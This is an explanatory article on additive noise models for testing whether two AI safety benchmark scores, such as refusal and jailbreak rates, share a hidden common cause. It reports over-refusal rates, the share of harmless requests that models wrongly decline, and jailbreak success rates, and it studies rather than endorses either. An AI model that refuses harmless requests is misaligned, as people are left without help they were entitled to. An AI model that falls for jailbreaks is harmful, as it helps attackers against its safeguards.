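# Testing with additive noise models whether two AI safety benchmark scores share a hidden common cause

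## What is being asked when two safety scores move together

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for scoring a language model's answers to them. Developers and outside testers run many such benchmarks on new models, and the scores often rise and fall together. For example, models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to fall for fewer of the tricks people use to get around their training. One behaviour may influence the other, or some unmeasured property of the models, called a common cause or confounder, may influence both. *Identifying confounders using additive noise models* (Janzing, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a test, first published in 2009, that tries to distinguish these explanations using only the models' scores on the two benchmarks.

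The answer affects how to interpret an improvement. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. That may well be right, but Astra is also newer and generally stronger, and a stronger model might recognize a disguised request without any additional safety work. If general capability drives both scores, a developer can raise both by scaling up and then present the result as safety progress, as Ren, Basart and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* (2024). If safety training drives them, the gain is evidence that the training works, and scaling alone should not be expected to produce it.

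### The three rates

The refusal rate is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that a model declines. The jailbreak rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of adversarially phrased harmful requests that the model complies with. Such a request might be put in a role-play or in a language that safety training barely covered. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) counts a refusal as wrong whenever a safe and plausible answer exists. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

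The table gives all three rates for a panel of five invented models. A panel is the set of models under analysis, and each model is one data point, however many prompts went into its scores.

| Model | Refusal rate | Jailbreak rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 48% | 4% |
| B | 74% | 41% | 9% |
| C | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| D | 93% | 17% | 21% |
| E | 98% | 5% | 33% |

The correlation between refusal and jailbreak rates here is −0.98. It is negative only because a higher jailbreak rate means a less safe model. Subtracting each jailbreak rate from 100 gives the share of attacks that failed, which correlates with refusal at +0.98. Refusal and over-refusal correlate at 0.85. Real panels are messier but can show similarly strong correlations. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation (computed from the models' rankings rather than their raw scores) of 0.89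 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones.

A rate of this kind depends on the scoring method as well as the model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks in low-resource languages had a mean success rate of 96.0% when the answers were scored by keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model judged them under the instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose scores depend partly on how specific and convincing an answer is. Keyword matching counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains no stock phrase of refusal, even if the answer would be useless to a criminal.

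### Four ways to produce the dependence

Call the refusal rate X and the jailbreak rate Y, and draw an arrow from a cause to its effect. Each of four drawings can make X and Y dependent, so that knowing one improves a guess about the other:

- X → Y: the behaviour behind the refusal rate affects the behaviour behind the jailbreak rate.
- Y → X: the effect runs the other way.
- X ← T → Y: a hidden variable T affects both, and neither affects the other.
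- X ← T → Y together with X → Y (or Y → X): T affects both, and there is a direct effect as well.

T is a latent variable, meaning that it has some value for every model but nobody has measured it. In the textbook case, countries with more breeding pairs of storks have more human births, and Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, name land area as the obvious T.

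The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events correlate, either one causes the other or they share a cause. He imagined a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through the example with numbers. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, they would coincide on 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%, of nights, but they coincide on 7.3%. Yet among the nights with bad food, the chance that both actors are ill is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the same as for unrelated illnesses. The dependence disappears when the common cause is held fixed, which Reichenbach described by saying that the cause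 "screens off" one effect from the other.

If capability, the hidden common cause T, fully explained why the two benchmark scores move together, the refusal rate would not help predict the jailbreak rate among models of equal capability. But with only the two scores and no measurement of T, nobody can hold T fixed to check this.

The four drawings leave out selection. Mooij and colleagues describe a mechanic who sees only cars that will not start. Among those cars, finding a charged battery makes a broken starter much more likely, although the two faults are unrelated in cars generally. In the same way, a leaderboard that admitted only models with a respectable score on at least one of two tests would create an artificial trade-off between the scores. The drawings also leave out feedback, where X and Y affect each other. Janzing and colleagues assume that neither selection nor feedback is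 present.

Two scores can also appear dependent by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks for AI agents across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so the first result was probably due to chance.

### What an arrow between two percentages could mean

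Mooij and colleagues say that X causes Y, drawn as an arrow from X to Y, if forcing X to take a different value while leaving the rest of the system alone changes the distribution of Y. But a refusal rate is a tally of past answers, so overwriting 74% with 90% in a spreadsheet doesn't change the jailbreak rate in the next column. A direct link between two scores therefore has to mean that what one score measures affects what the other measures, without the effect passing through a common cause. People who say one score drives another may mean at least three different things, two of which don't fit that description.

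The scores may overlap by construction. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, counts rephrasing a request as part of the attack and not as a new test item. A tester can put the same behaviours to a model twice, once plainly and once under attack. If the attack is weak, the model responds the same way both times, and the jailbreak rate is just 100 minus the refusal rate. In the invented table, the two rates add up to between 103 and 115 in every row, which is close enough to 100 to raise some suspicion of overlap. Scores that overlap in this way should not be joined by a causal arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that hitting the keys L-e-w does not cause anyone to type "Lewis", because it is part of typing "Lewis".

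Overlap can also come from the scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, split five benchmarks into prompts and scorers and ran all 25 combinations on 13 models, generating each answer once and reusing it for every scorer. Swapping the scorer changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though they call this result suggestive because they tested so few models. One scorer marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while another marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. They also list non-refusal as one component of the StrongREJECT score, so a jailbreak rate computed that way partly measures how often a model doesn't refuse.

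Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar effect with 53 models. They used tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to study what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. Sharing a format, meaning that both benchmarks used a language model as judge or neither did, strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.526), while aiming at the same concept did not (−0.058). This should lower confidence in a result from Wang and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on harmful agent tasks and resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for the models' results on two knowledge tests. Both scores count harmful compliance and rely on graders from OpenAI's model family, as Wang and colleagues point out.

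Suppose instead that each model has a general disposition to refuse, stronger in some models than in others, which operates whatever the prompt. A stronger disposition would raise the refusal rate, lower the jailbreak rate and, as a side effect, raise the over-refusal rate. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, extract a factor of this sort from safety scores and label it "refusal strictness". Developers can also make the disposition adjustable. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its "refusal boundary" can become more conservative for users who may be high-risk, and changing that one setting would presumably shift all three rates.

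Anthropic's releases show both the pattern and an exception to it. On cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests, and by Anthropic's account its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. So models must differ in how well they recognize harmful requests, as well as in their general readiness to refuse.

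Readiness to refuse is an unmeasured variable that affects both scores, so it is a hidden common cause (X ← T → Y), not a case of refusal causing jailbreak resistance. A test that detects a hidden common cause does not show what that cause is. A positive result therefore cannot establish safetywashing by itself, because caution would explain it as well as capability would.

That leaves training. A developer may train against one benchmark and in doing so change the score on another. For *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on three mixes of data:

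| Share of attack examples in training | Attack success rate | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.7% | 2% |
| 15% | 0.55% | 2.7% |
| 16% | 0.39% | 4.3% |

In this experiment, the researchers intervened on one behaviour and another changed. Of the evidence available, this comes closest to showing that one score affects another. But the mixes also differed in their benign data, so the attack examples were not the only thing that changed. The researchers also picked these three models because they lay on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other candidate did better on both scores. Models on such a frontier must show a trade-off, in which the better a model does on one score, the worse it does on the other.

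When the data come from many developers, how hard each developer trained against jailbreaks is another unmeasured quantity that differs between models and affects both scores. In a panel, even this kind of link could be mistaken for a common cause.

### Why a correlation cannot decide

Suppose someone has ruled out overlap, selection and luck. Both scores are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with the jailbreak rate flipped so that higher is safer, and their correlation is 0.6. Every row of the next table produces that correlation. T also has variance 1, and "noise" means separate, normally distributed random variation, with its variance in brackets.

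| Structure | X | Y | Change in Y if someone forces X up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | noise (1) | 0.6X + noise (0.64) | 0.6 |
| Y → X | 0.6Y + noise (0.64) | noise (1) | 0 |
| X ← T → Y | 0.75T + noise (0.4375) | 0.8T + noise (0.36) | 0 |
| T and a direct effect | 0.5T + noise (0.75) | 0.5T + 0.35X + noise (0.4525) | 0.35 |

A developer would care about the last column, but it can't be inferred from the correlation. Collecting more models would not help. Because every relation here is linear and every component is normally distributed, all four rows give the same joint distribution of X and Y, so no statistic computed from the two scores can distinguish between them. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) gives the usual solution, which is to intervene by changing X and observing whether Y responds.

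A causal structure is identifiable if the model's assumptions and the joint distribution of the observed variables together determine it uniquely. The structures in the table are not identifiable. Distinguishing them without an intervention requires assumptions that at most one of them can satisfy. Additive noise models base these assumptions on regression residuals.

A residual is what remains of one score after subtracting the value predicted from the other. For the five invented models, in their original percentages, a straight line fitted to predict the jailbreak rate from the refusal rate drops by about 1.19 points for each extra point of refusal. It predicts 36.6% for model B, whose actual jailbreak rate is 41%, so model B's residual is 4.4 points. If X affects Y, and everything else affecting Y only adds noise unrelated to X, then the residuals from the correct curve should be statistically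 independent of X. Knowing a model's refusal rate should then give no information about its residual, including its sign, likely size and spread.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, a caution setting might take the values −1, 0 and +1 equally often, with one complaint at either extreme and none in the middle. The correlation between setting and complaints is exactly zero, because the fall in complaints from −1 to 0 cancels the rise from 0 to +1. But the two are not independent, because the setting determines the number of complaints.

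The difference between zero correlation and independence matters because an ordinary least-squares fit, like the one used for the line above, leaves residuals that have zero correlation with the predictor by arithmetic alone. This happens whichever way the causation runs, so finding zero correlation doesn't help to identify the cause. The fit doesn't guarantee that the residuals are independent of the predictor, so a failure of independence can count against a proposed causal diagram. However, scores crowded against 0% or 100% can also make independence fail for reasons unrelated to causes.

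Janzing and colleagues extend this idea to a hidden T. In their model, each score is a function of T plus its own independent noise, and the two direct arrows are special cases in which one of the noises is zero. They acknowledge that the method fails when the functions are linear and the distributions are normal, as in the table above. When the functions are nonlinear, they argue, the data will generally fit only one of X → Y, Y → X and X ← T → Y. If T and a direct effect are both present, usually no model of this form fits.

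## How two variables can reveal a hidden third

The test for a common cause grew out of a simpler test, for two variables with no hidden cause behind them. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, wanted to tell which of the two variables is the cause. They assumed that the effect is a function of the cause plus additive noise:

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X.

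If X causes Y, Y scatters around the curve f in the same way at every value of X, but the scatter of X usually changes with Y. Hoyer and colleagues illustrate this with the curve x + x³. Suppose the noise lies between −1 and 1. The curve is shallow near X = 0, so a Y of 0 could come from any X between about −0.68 and 0.68. It is much steeper near X = 2, so a Y of 10 could only come from an X between about 1.92 and 2.07. Writing X as a function of Y plus noise would therefore take far more noise at Y = 0 than at Y = 10. An additive noise model doesn't allow the noise to depend on Y, so only X → Y fits.

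Hoyer and colleagues proved that the reverse model nearly always fails like this. It fits as well as the forward model only if the curve, the distribution of X and the distribution of the noise together satisfy a particular differential equation. Under a mild condition on the curve and the noise, the distributions of X that satisfy it form a space of at most three dimensions within the infinite-dimensional space of all distributions, so a reversible relationship requires a coincidence. When X and the noise are both normal, for example, only a straight line is reversible. The proof assumes smooth functions and probability densities that are positive everywhere, but percentages confined between 0 and 100 have zero density outside that range.

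*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) lists five classes that contain all the exceptions, following earlier work by Zhang and Hyvärinen. The exceptions never include a curve that both rises and falls. In one exception, from Hoyer and colleagues, Y = −X + N, where X and N both follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution that hydrologists use to model the worst flood of the year. Then X also equals log(1 + exp(−Y)) plus noise that is independent of Y, so an additive noise model fits perfectly in both directions.

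To apply the idea, Hoyer and colleagues fit a curve in each direction and test whether the residuals are independent of the supposed cause. The p-value is the probability of finding residuals at least this dependent by chance if the model is right, so a tiny p-value counts against the model. They tried three pairs of variables whose causal direction is not in doubt:

| Data | p-value, true direction | p-value, reverse direction |
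|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser: length of an eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone (a shellfish): age → shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 349 German weather stations: altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The true direction fits better each time, but the weather result is weaker than it looks. In their simulations, Hoyer and colleagues rejected a model when its p-value fell below 0.02. The altitude → temperature model also fails by that standard, and the only evidence for it is that the reverse model fits much worse. The abalone data don't quite satisfy the assumptions either, because shell length varies more at some ages than at others.

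Sometimes the model fits in neither direction. When Hoyer and colleagues shifted the geyser data by one step, pairing each wait with the length of the eruption that followed it, they got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ in one direction and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ in the other. They concluded only that the true mechanism must be more complex than their model. One possibility is a hidden common cause, which the direct test assumes is absent.

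### The confounder model

Janzing and colleagues added the missing variable. In their confounder model, a hidden T affects both observed variables and each has its own additive noise:

X = u(T) + N_X
Y = v(T) + N_Y

T, N_X and N_Y are jointly independent, which means that knowing any two of them gives no information about the third. Suppose X is the refusal rate, Y is the jailbreak rate and T is general capability. The function u describes how refusal changes with capability. N_X covers everything else that affects the refusal rate but not the jailbreak rate. It includes model-specific variation, such as one developer's unusually strict policy on questions about weapons, and sampling error, because the benchmark has a finite number of prompts.

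The independence assumption is hard to meet. If the same language model grades both benchmarks and is lenient with long-winded answers, its leniency affects both noises, so they are no longer independent. The model would also fail if capability and caution both affected the two scores but in different proportions, because Janzing and colleagues allow for only one hidden variable, which takes a single numerical value for each language model. They further assume that u and v are smooth, that there is no feedback or selection, and that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, which six versions of the same model family hardly are.

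Because nobody observes T, its units are arbitrary. Replacing T by −T or T³ and adjusting u and v to match leaves both scores unchanged. Janzing and colleagues therefore treat two versions of the additive noise model as the same if they have the same noise distributions and the same joint distribution of u(T) and v(T). The two scores can reveal at most the curve that the points (u(T), v(T)) trace, how densely the AI models lie along it, and how much noise surrounds it in each direction.

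The causal conclusion depends on the noise:

- If N_X is zero and u is invertible, X causes Y.
- If N_Y is zero and v is invertible, Y causes X.
- If both noises are sizeable, X and Y have a common cause.
- If no version of the model fits, the truth is none of these.

If N_X is zero, the model describes a direct effect of X on Y as long as u is invertible, meaning it never takes the same value twice. The refusal rate then determines T exactly, so T = u⁻¹(X). Substituting this into the equation for Y gives Y = v(u⁻¹(X)) + N_Y, which is the direct model of Hoyer and colleagues with f = v∘u⁻¹. The substitution fails if u is not invertible. For example, if T = −1 and T = 1 produced the same refusal rate, two models with that rate could still have different jailbreak rates because of T, and the conclusion would be a common cause. Janzing and colleagues exclude the case where both noises are zero,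 in which each score would determine the other exactly and the direction would be undecidable.

A direct effect on top of a common cause usually leads to the last conclusion in the list. If the refusal rate raises or lowers the jailbreak rate, then N_X affects Y through X. The residuals of the two scores after accounting for T then share a component, which the confounder model rules out. But a failure to fit doesn't show that a direct effect is the reason. *Score matching through the roof* (2024) shows that, with nonlinear effects and additive noise, the joint distribution can reveal a direct effect between two observed variables even when hidden causes act on them, provided that the contributions of the hidden causes simply add to the rest.

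### A ratio without a threshold

In practice, no benchmark score has exactly zero noise. Suppose X causes Y, but an analyst records X with a small measurement error. The recorded X and Y then fit the confounder model with two nonzero noises and the true X as the hidden common cause. An analyst who applied the rule strictly would report a common cause, although only the exact value of X is hidden. Janzing and colleagues think it makes more sense to ignore the difference between a quantity and a good measurement of it. So they rescale both variables to variance 1 and compare the noise variances. They conclude X → Y if Var N_X / Var N_Y is far below 1 and u is invertible, and Y → X if the ratio is far above 1 and v is invertible.

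They give no threshold for "far" and say that none can be derived mathematically, because there is no mathematical way to decide when a measurement is close enough to count as the thing itself. Their example is fairly permissive. In a simulation, they drew N_X from a range 0.016 wide and N_Y from a range 0.0015 wide, so the true ratio of the variances was about 114 before any rescaling. Their algorithm estimated a ratio of about 5, which they took to mean Y → X. A direct model from Y to X also fitted the data (p = 0.97), which they cited as support.

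The missing threshold matters for benchmark scores because the ratio depends on the number of prompts. Suppose that a model's true refusal rate, the rate it would show over unlimited prompts, directly affects its jailbreak rate. True refusal rates in the panel have a standard deviation of 10 points, and N_Y makes up 30% of the variance of the jailbreak rate. With 200 prompts and a typical refusal rate of 80%, sampling error adds a variance of about 8 squared points to the true variance of 100. N_X is then 8/108, or 7%, of the variance of the measured rate, and the ratio is 0.25. If a ratio of 5 is enough for Y → X, then 0.2 is enough for X → Y, and 0.25 is close to that. With only 50 prompts, but the same models and the same causal relation between their behaviours, the sampling variance rises to 32, N_X rises to 24% of the total and the ratio becomes 0.81, which looks like a common cause.

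An analyst who gets a ratio near 1 should work out how much of each noise term is sampling error before concluding that the two scores share a common cause in any interesting sense.

### How curvature separates the two noises

The ratio is useful only if we can infer two noise variances from two observed scores. Janzing and colleagues show how this is possible when the noise is small and the curve bends.

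Suppose u and v are both invertible. The units of T are arbitrary, so we can choose them to make u(T) = T. The model is then X = T + N_X and Y = v(T) + N_Y. Let w be the inverse of v, which gives T from a noise-free Y.

Now take only the models whose jailbreak rate equals some value y. Without noise their rates would have been y − N_Y, which differs from model to model. Going from y to y − N_Y along the curve changes T by about −w′(y) × N_Y, where w′(y) is the slope of w at y. With β = −w′(y), this gives

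T ≈ w(y) + βN_Y, and therefore X ≈ w(y) + βN_Y + N_X.

Both noises have mean zero, so the average refusal rate among these models, E(X | y), is about w(y). Repeating the calculation at other values of y traces out the whole curve and its slope at each point. And since the two noises are independent, their variances add:

Var(X | y) ≈ Var N_X + β² Var N_Y.

A little noise in Y produces a lot of scatter in X where w is steep but hardly any where w is flat, so most of the scatter in flat stretches is N_X. Comparing a steep stretch with a flat one therefore separates the noise in Y from N_X.

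For example, let the scores have variance 1 and let |β| be 0.5 at one value of y and 2 at another. Among models at the flatter place the variance of X is 0.05, and among models at the steeper place it is 0.20. Then

Var N_X + 0.25 Var N_Y = 0.05
Var N_X + 4 Var N_Y = 0.20.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 3.75 Var N_Y = 0.15, so Var N_Y = 0.04. Putting this back gives Var N_X = 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The noises are equally large, the ratio is 1 and the conclusion is a common cause. A direct effect in either direction would have left a different pattern on the same curve:

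| Explanation | Var N_X | Var N_Y | Var(X \| y) where \|β\| = 0.5 | Var(X \| y) where \|β\| = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Y → X | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Common cause | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If Y causes X, the scatter of X is the same everywhere, as in the direct test. If X causes Y, the scatter grows with the square of the slope, here sixteenfold. If they share a common cause, the growth is somewhere in between. We attribute any change in scatter along the curve to the slope, but a benchmark that is noisier for some models than for others could easily produce the same pattern, and the estimates will then be wrong.

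Janzing and colleagues use three values of y for this calculation because their general lemma does not require the noises to have mean zero. If the means are zero, two values are enough. The lemma extends to higher moments, the averages of the third, fourth and further powers of the noise, which describe its skewness and the weight of its tails. Finding the moments up to the nth requires n + 1 places where the curve has different slopes. If the moments do not grow too fast, together they determine the full distribution of each noise. However, the approximation gets worse for higher moments, so the variances are the realistic target.

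### What the 2009 theorem proved

Nearly every step of the calculation is approximate. The curve must bend, but the noise must be small compared with the distance over which it bends. T must also be spread fairly evenly. If models became rapidly rarer as T increased, a model with a given Y would more likely have an ordinary T and unusual noise than an extreme T, and N_Y would no longer average zero among the selected models.

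Theorem 1 of Janzing and colleagues makes this precise by taking a limit. They enlarge the curve by a factor ℓ in both directions while keeping the noise distributions fixed, so as ℓ grows, the noise becomes smaller relative to the curve and the curve bends more gently. The error in every computed moment of N_X and N_Y shrinks to zero as ℓ goes to infinity, so the observed distribution determines the distributions of both noises in the limit.

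This is weaker than identifiability at any actual level of noise. The theorem allows two different confounder models to produce exactly the same distribution of X and Y for some finite ℓ. It also assumes that both functions are invertible and that the data came from a confounder model. Janzing and colleagues conjectured that the model is generically identifiable, meaning in all but rare special cases, under technical conditions that they left to future work. They expected their method to handle strong noise too, given more data.

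Applying the method to safety benchmarks requires the stronger statement. In the worked example, each noise term accounted for 4% of its variable's variance, which would give a correlation of about 0.96 if the relationship were roughly linear. At a correlation of 0.6, equal noise terms would each account for about 40%, which is far from the limit that the theorem describes.

### Straight lines and normal distributions

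No general proof can cover the linear case with normal distributions, where, as the earlier table of four causal structures showed, a correlation of 0.6 fits them all. Within the confounder model, the same correlation leaves the ratio of the noises undetermined. Write X = aT + N_X and Y = bT + N_Y, where X, Y and T all have variance 1. The numbers a and b, called loadings, measure how strongly each score depends on T. The correlation is their product ab, and the noise variances are 1 − a² and 1 − b². Every pair of loadings between 0.6 and 1 whose product is 0.6 fits:

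| a | b | Var N_X | Var N_Y | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.64 | X → Y |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.56 | unclear (ratio 0.34) |
| 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.40 | 0.40 | common cause |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | Y → X |

All four rows describe the same data, so when a method returns one of these conclusions, the choice depends on something other than the data, such as where the method's search started.

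We cannot determine the two unknown variances here because we have only one equation for them. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so the equation for Var(X | y) is the same at every value of y. In this example, Var(X | y) is always 0.64.

A slight nonlinearity restores identifiability in theory, but a finite sample may not reveal it. Hoyer and colleagues simulated the direct case, where X causes Y, with normally distributed variables, using Y = X + bX³ + N and 300 data points per trial. They could identify the causal direction when the nonlinearity, set by b, was strong enough, but near b = 0 both the correct and the reverse model passed the test. Few panels include 300 language models, and the confounder model has two noise terms to estimate, while the direct model has one.

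### The same model in econometrics

Economists had been working on the same equations for a different purpose. They often want to know how an outcome depends on some quantity that they can measure only with error. If u is invertible, T can again have the units of X, and the confounder model becomes

X = T + N_X
Y = g(T) + N_Y, with g = v∘u⁻¹.

This is the classical errors-in-variables model, where T is the true value, X is a faulty measurement of it and g is the curve economists want to estimate. *Measurement systems* (Schennach, 2021) calls a measurement error "strongly classical" if it has mean zero and is independent of the true value, and N_X meets both conditions. Economists treat N_X as a nuisance to remove, whereas Janzing and colleagues want to know its size. If the distribution of X and Y determines g and the distributions of T and both noises, then both the curve and the size of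 N_X can be recovered from it.

Economists long assumed that this was impossible without further information, such as a second measurement or a known error distribution. *Nonparametric identification of the classical errors-in-variables model without side information* (Hu, Lewbel and Schennach, 2007) proved that X and Y alone are enough if g is smooth and monotonic, apart from one narrow family of exceptions. This result covers much of what Janzing and colleagues conjectured two years later for two invertible functions, though their paper does not cite it. *Nonparametric Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Classical Measurement Error Models* (Schennach and Hu, 2013) extended the result to curves that change direction a finite number of times.

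The theorem holds at any level of noise. It has the following regularity conditions, which *Identifiable causal inference with noisy treatment and no side information* (2023) reproduces almost word for word in an appendix:

- T, N_X and N_Y are mutually independent, and both noises have mean zero.
- The characteristic function of each noise (the Fourier transform of its distribution) is never zero. Those of T and g(T) may be zero at some points but not throughout any interval.
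- T has a bounded probability density on a single interval, which may be infinite.
- g is continuously differentiable, and its slope is zero at only finitely many points. Near any such point the density of T is continuous and positive.

These conditions are mild by the standards of the field, but they exclude some ordinary cases. The theorem does not cover the simulations of Janzing and colleagues, who drew their noise from uniform distributions, because the characteristic function of uniform noise has zeros. A panel with a cluster of weak models, a cluster of strong ones and none in between would violate the condition on T.

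Given these conditions, g and the distributions of T and both noises are identifiable unless g has the form

g(t) = a + b ln(e^(ct) + d)

for some constants a, b, c and d. With d above zero, this curve is nearly straight on one side and gradually levels off on the other. A safety score that improves steadily with capability and then flattens near its best value could look much like it. The shape alone does no harm, however. Identification then fails only if, in addition, T has a density of the form

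A exp(−Be^(Ct) + CDt) (e^(Ct) + E)^(−F)

and N_Y has an extreme value component, which means that N_Y is the sum of two independent parts, one of them from the family of distributions that includes the Gumbel. Swapping the roles of X and Y turns a case with d below zero into one with d above zero. With d = 0 the curve is a straight line, and Schennach and Hu's condition for failure is that T is normal and at least one of the noises has a normal component. The example with a correlation of 0.6 is of this kind.

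The Gumbel example of Hoyer and colleagues belongs to the same family. The curve that predicts X from Y is log(1 + exp(−Y)), which is the exceptional form with a = 0, b = 1, c = −1 and d = 1, and the densities of Y and the noise also have the required forms. The curve that predicts Y from X is a straight line, and no variable or noise term is normally distributed. Both descriptions produce the same data, so neither is identifiable. The theorem's condition for straight lines covers only normal distributions, so it is too narrow. Peters and colleagues do include straight lines with certain non-normal variables among their exceptions for the direct case.

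An analyst has little reason to worry that a panel falls exactly into the exceptional family. If T is normal, a curve that levels off in this way is not an exception, because a normal density doesn't have the form the theorem requires. The only remaining exception is the straight line, which is a concern because many real relationships are close to linear, with variables that are close to normally distributed.

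### How far this settles the conjecture

When u is invertible, Schennach and Hu's theorem gives essentially the result Janzing and colleagues hoped for, without their small-noise limit. The same holds for an invertible v, with X and Y exchanged. These are also the cases that matter for finding a direct effect, because Janzing and colleagues conclude that X causes Y, or Y causes X, only when the function is invertible.

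The theorem does not apply when the curve (u(T), v(T)) doubles back in both directions. A later paper, *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy, 2020), covers that case. It treats the pair (u(T), v(T)) as a two-dimensional signal with independent noise in each dimension. The signal and both noise distributions are identifiable, up to a shift in their means, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. The proof relies on the two parts of the signal being dependent while the two noises are independent.

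Two conditions replace the earlier ones. The signal's tails must be lighter than a normal distribution's, which is always true of a bounded signal, and its two parts must be dependent in a fairly weak technical sense. The second condition holds if some range of X values and some range of Y values each belong to only one stretch of the curve, by the argument that Gassiat and colleagues use for errors-in-variables models. The known failures don't meet the tail condition, because a normal T is exactly on its boundary and Gumbel variables have a heavier tail.

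So for most curves that an analyst would consider, at most one confounder model can match a given distribution of X and Y. That model may still be wrong, because two hidden causes, or noise that varies along the curve, could produce a distribution that happens to fit it. Identifying the confounder model also does not determine the value of T for each language model. As Schennach explains for measurement problems in general, every data point has more unknowns than observations, so only statistical properties such as T's distribution can be recovered. An analyst could in principle learn that a common cause exists and how strongly it affects each score, but could not rank the language models by it with any precision.

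The theorems also assume complete knowledge of the joint distribution, which no finite panel provides. For signals spread over the plane, Gassiat and colleagues show that the squared error of the best possible estimate of the signal's density falls only as an inverse power of log n / log log n, where n is the number of data points. Going from 30 data points to a million less than doubles that ratio. This rate only roughly indicates how hard the problem is, because a signal that lies on a curve has no density of this kind, and two noise variances are less to estimate than a whole distribution.

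The simulations in *Identifiable causal inference with noisy treatment and no side information* are more encouraging, although they used an additional observed variable and assumed normal noise. The estimated noise levels seemed to converge on the true ones as the data grew, but the datasets ranged from 1,000 to 16,000 points. The method nearly always overestimated the noise in Y and tended to underestimate the noise in X. In the test of Janzing and colleagues, both errors would lower the ratio Var N_X / Var N_Y and so make a common cause look like a direct effect of X on Y.

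## Running the test on a panel of models

The test uses a table with one row per language model and one column per score, and the table rarely has more than 200 rows. How the analyst builds it mostly determines how close the rows are to independent draws and how close the two noise terms are to being unrelated.

### Collecting the scores

Shared prompts make N_X and N_Y dependent, just as a shared judge does, because a model's chance success or failure on a shared prompt affects both scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models, using each benchmark's prescribed judge. AdvBench used a search for stock phrases, SORRY-Bench used a fine-tuned model, and HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard both used a language model as judge. An analyst comparing HarmBench with OR-Bench-Hard could rescore one set of saved answers with an unrelated judge, which takes much less compute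 than generating new answers. Searching for duplicate prompts is also worthwhile, because benchmark makers borrow from each other.

Running each benchmark twice gives an estimate of the sampling error in each noise term. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, but the verdicts still changed between runs. In the median case, a model's verdict differed on 2.8% of the prompts in Do-Not-Answer. On TruthfulQA, where a small change in wording can move an answer across the judge's threshold, it differed on 25%. Many of these changes cancel out in the overall rate, so the analyst should compare the overall rates from the two runs directly.

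Both benchmarks should also run at about the same time. For one model in the study, accessed through an online service, answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those given two months earlier, compared with the 2.0% expected from repeated runs. The provider had presumably changed something without changing the model's name. If one score comes from before such a change and the other from after it, the row combines scores from two different models.

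Some rows will be incomplete. Of the 192 models, 169 had responses on all eight benchmarks and only 134 had a valid verdict on every item. An analyst comparing two benchmarks needs valid scores on only those two, and so should lose fewer models.

### How many independent rows a panel has

Of the 192 models, 36 are Qwen models from Alibaba. Mistral, OpenAI and Google supply another 52, so four of the 36 developers account for nearly half the panel. Suppose the Qwen models have similar capability and, because of a single decision at Alibaba, all refuse about five points less than the curve predicts. They then form a clump below the curve in the scatter plot, and the residuals appear to depend on T. A test that treats the 36 models as independent may then reject a correct confounder model.

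Grouping models by developer catches some related models but misses others. The roster lists models built on Meta's Llama under NVIDIA and Nous Research, and DeepSeek's entries include versions of Llama and Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Model cards don't always identify the exact base model, because some give only "Llama" without the version. *LLM DNA* (2025) compares models by their answers instead. Across 305 models, those from the same organization and family clustered tightly, fine-tuned models stayed close to their base models, and the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's outputs were close to other Qwen models.

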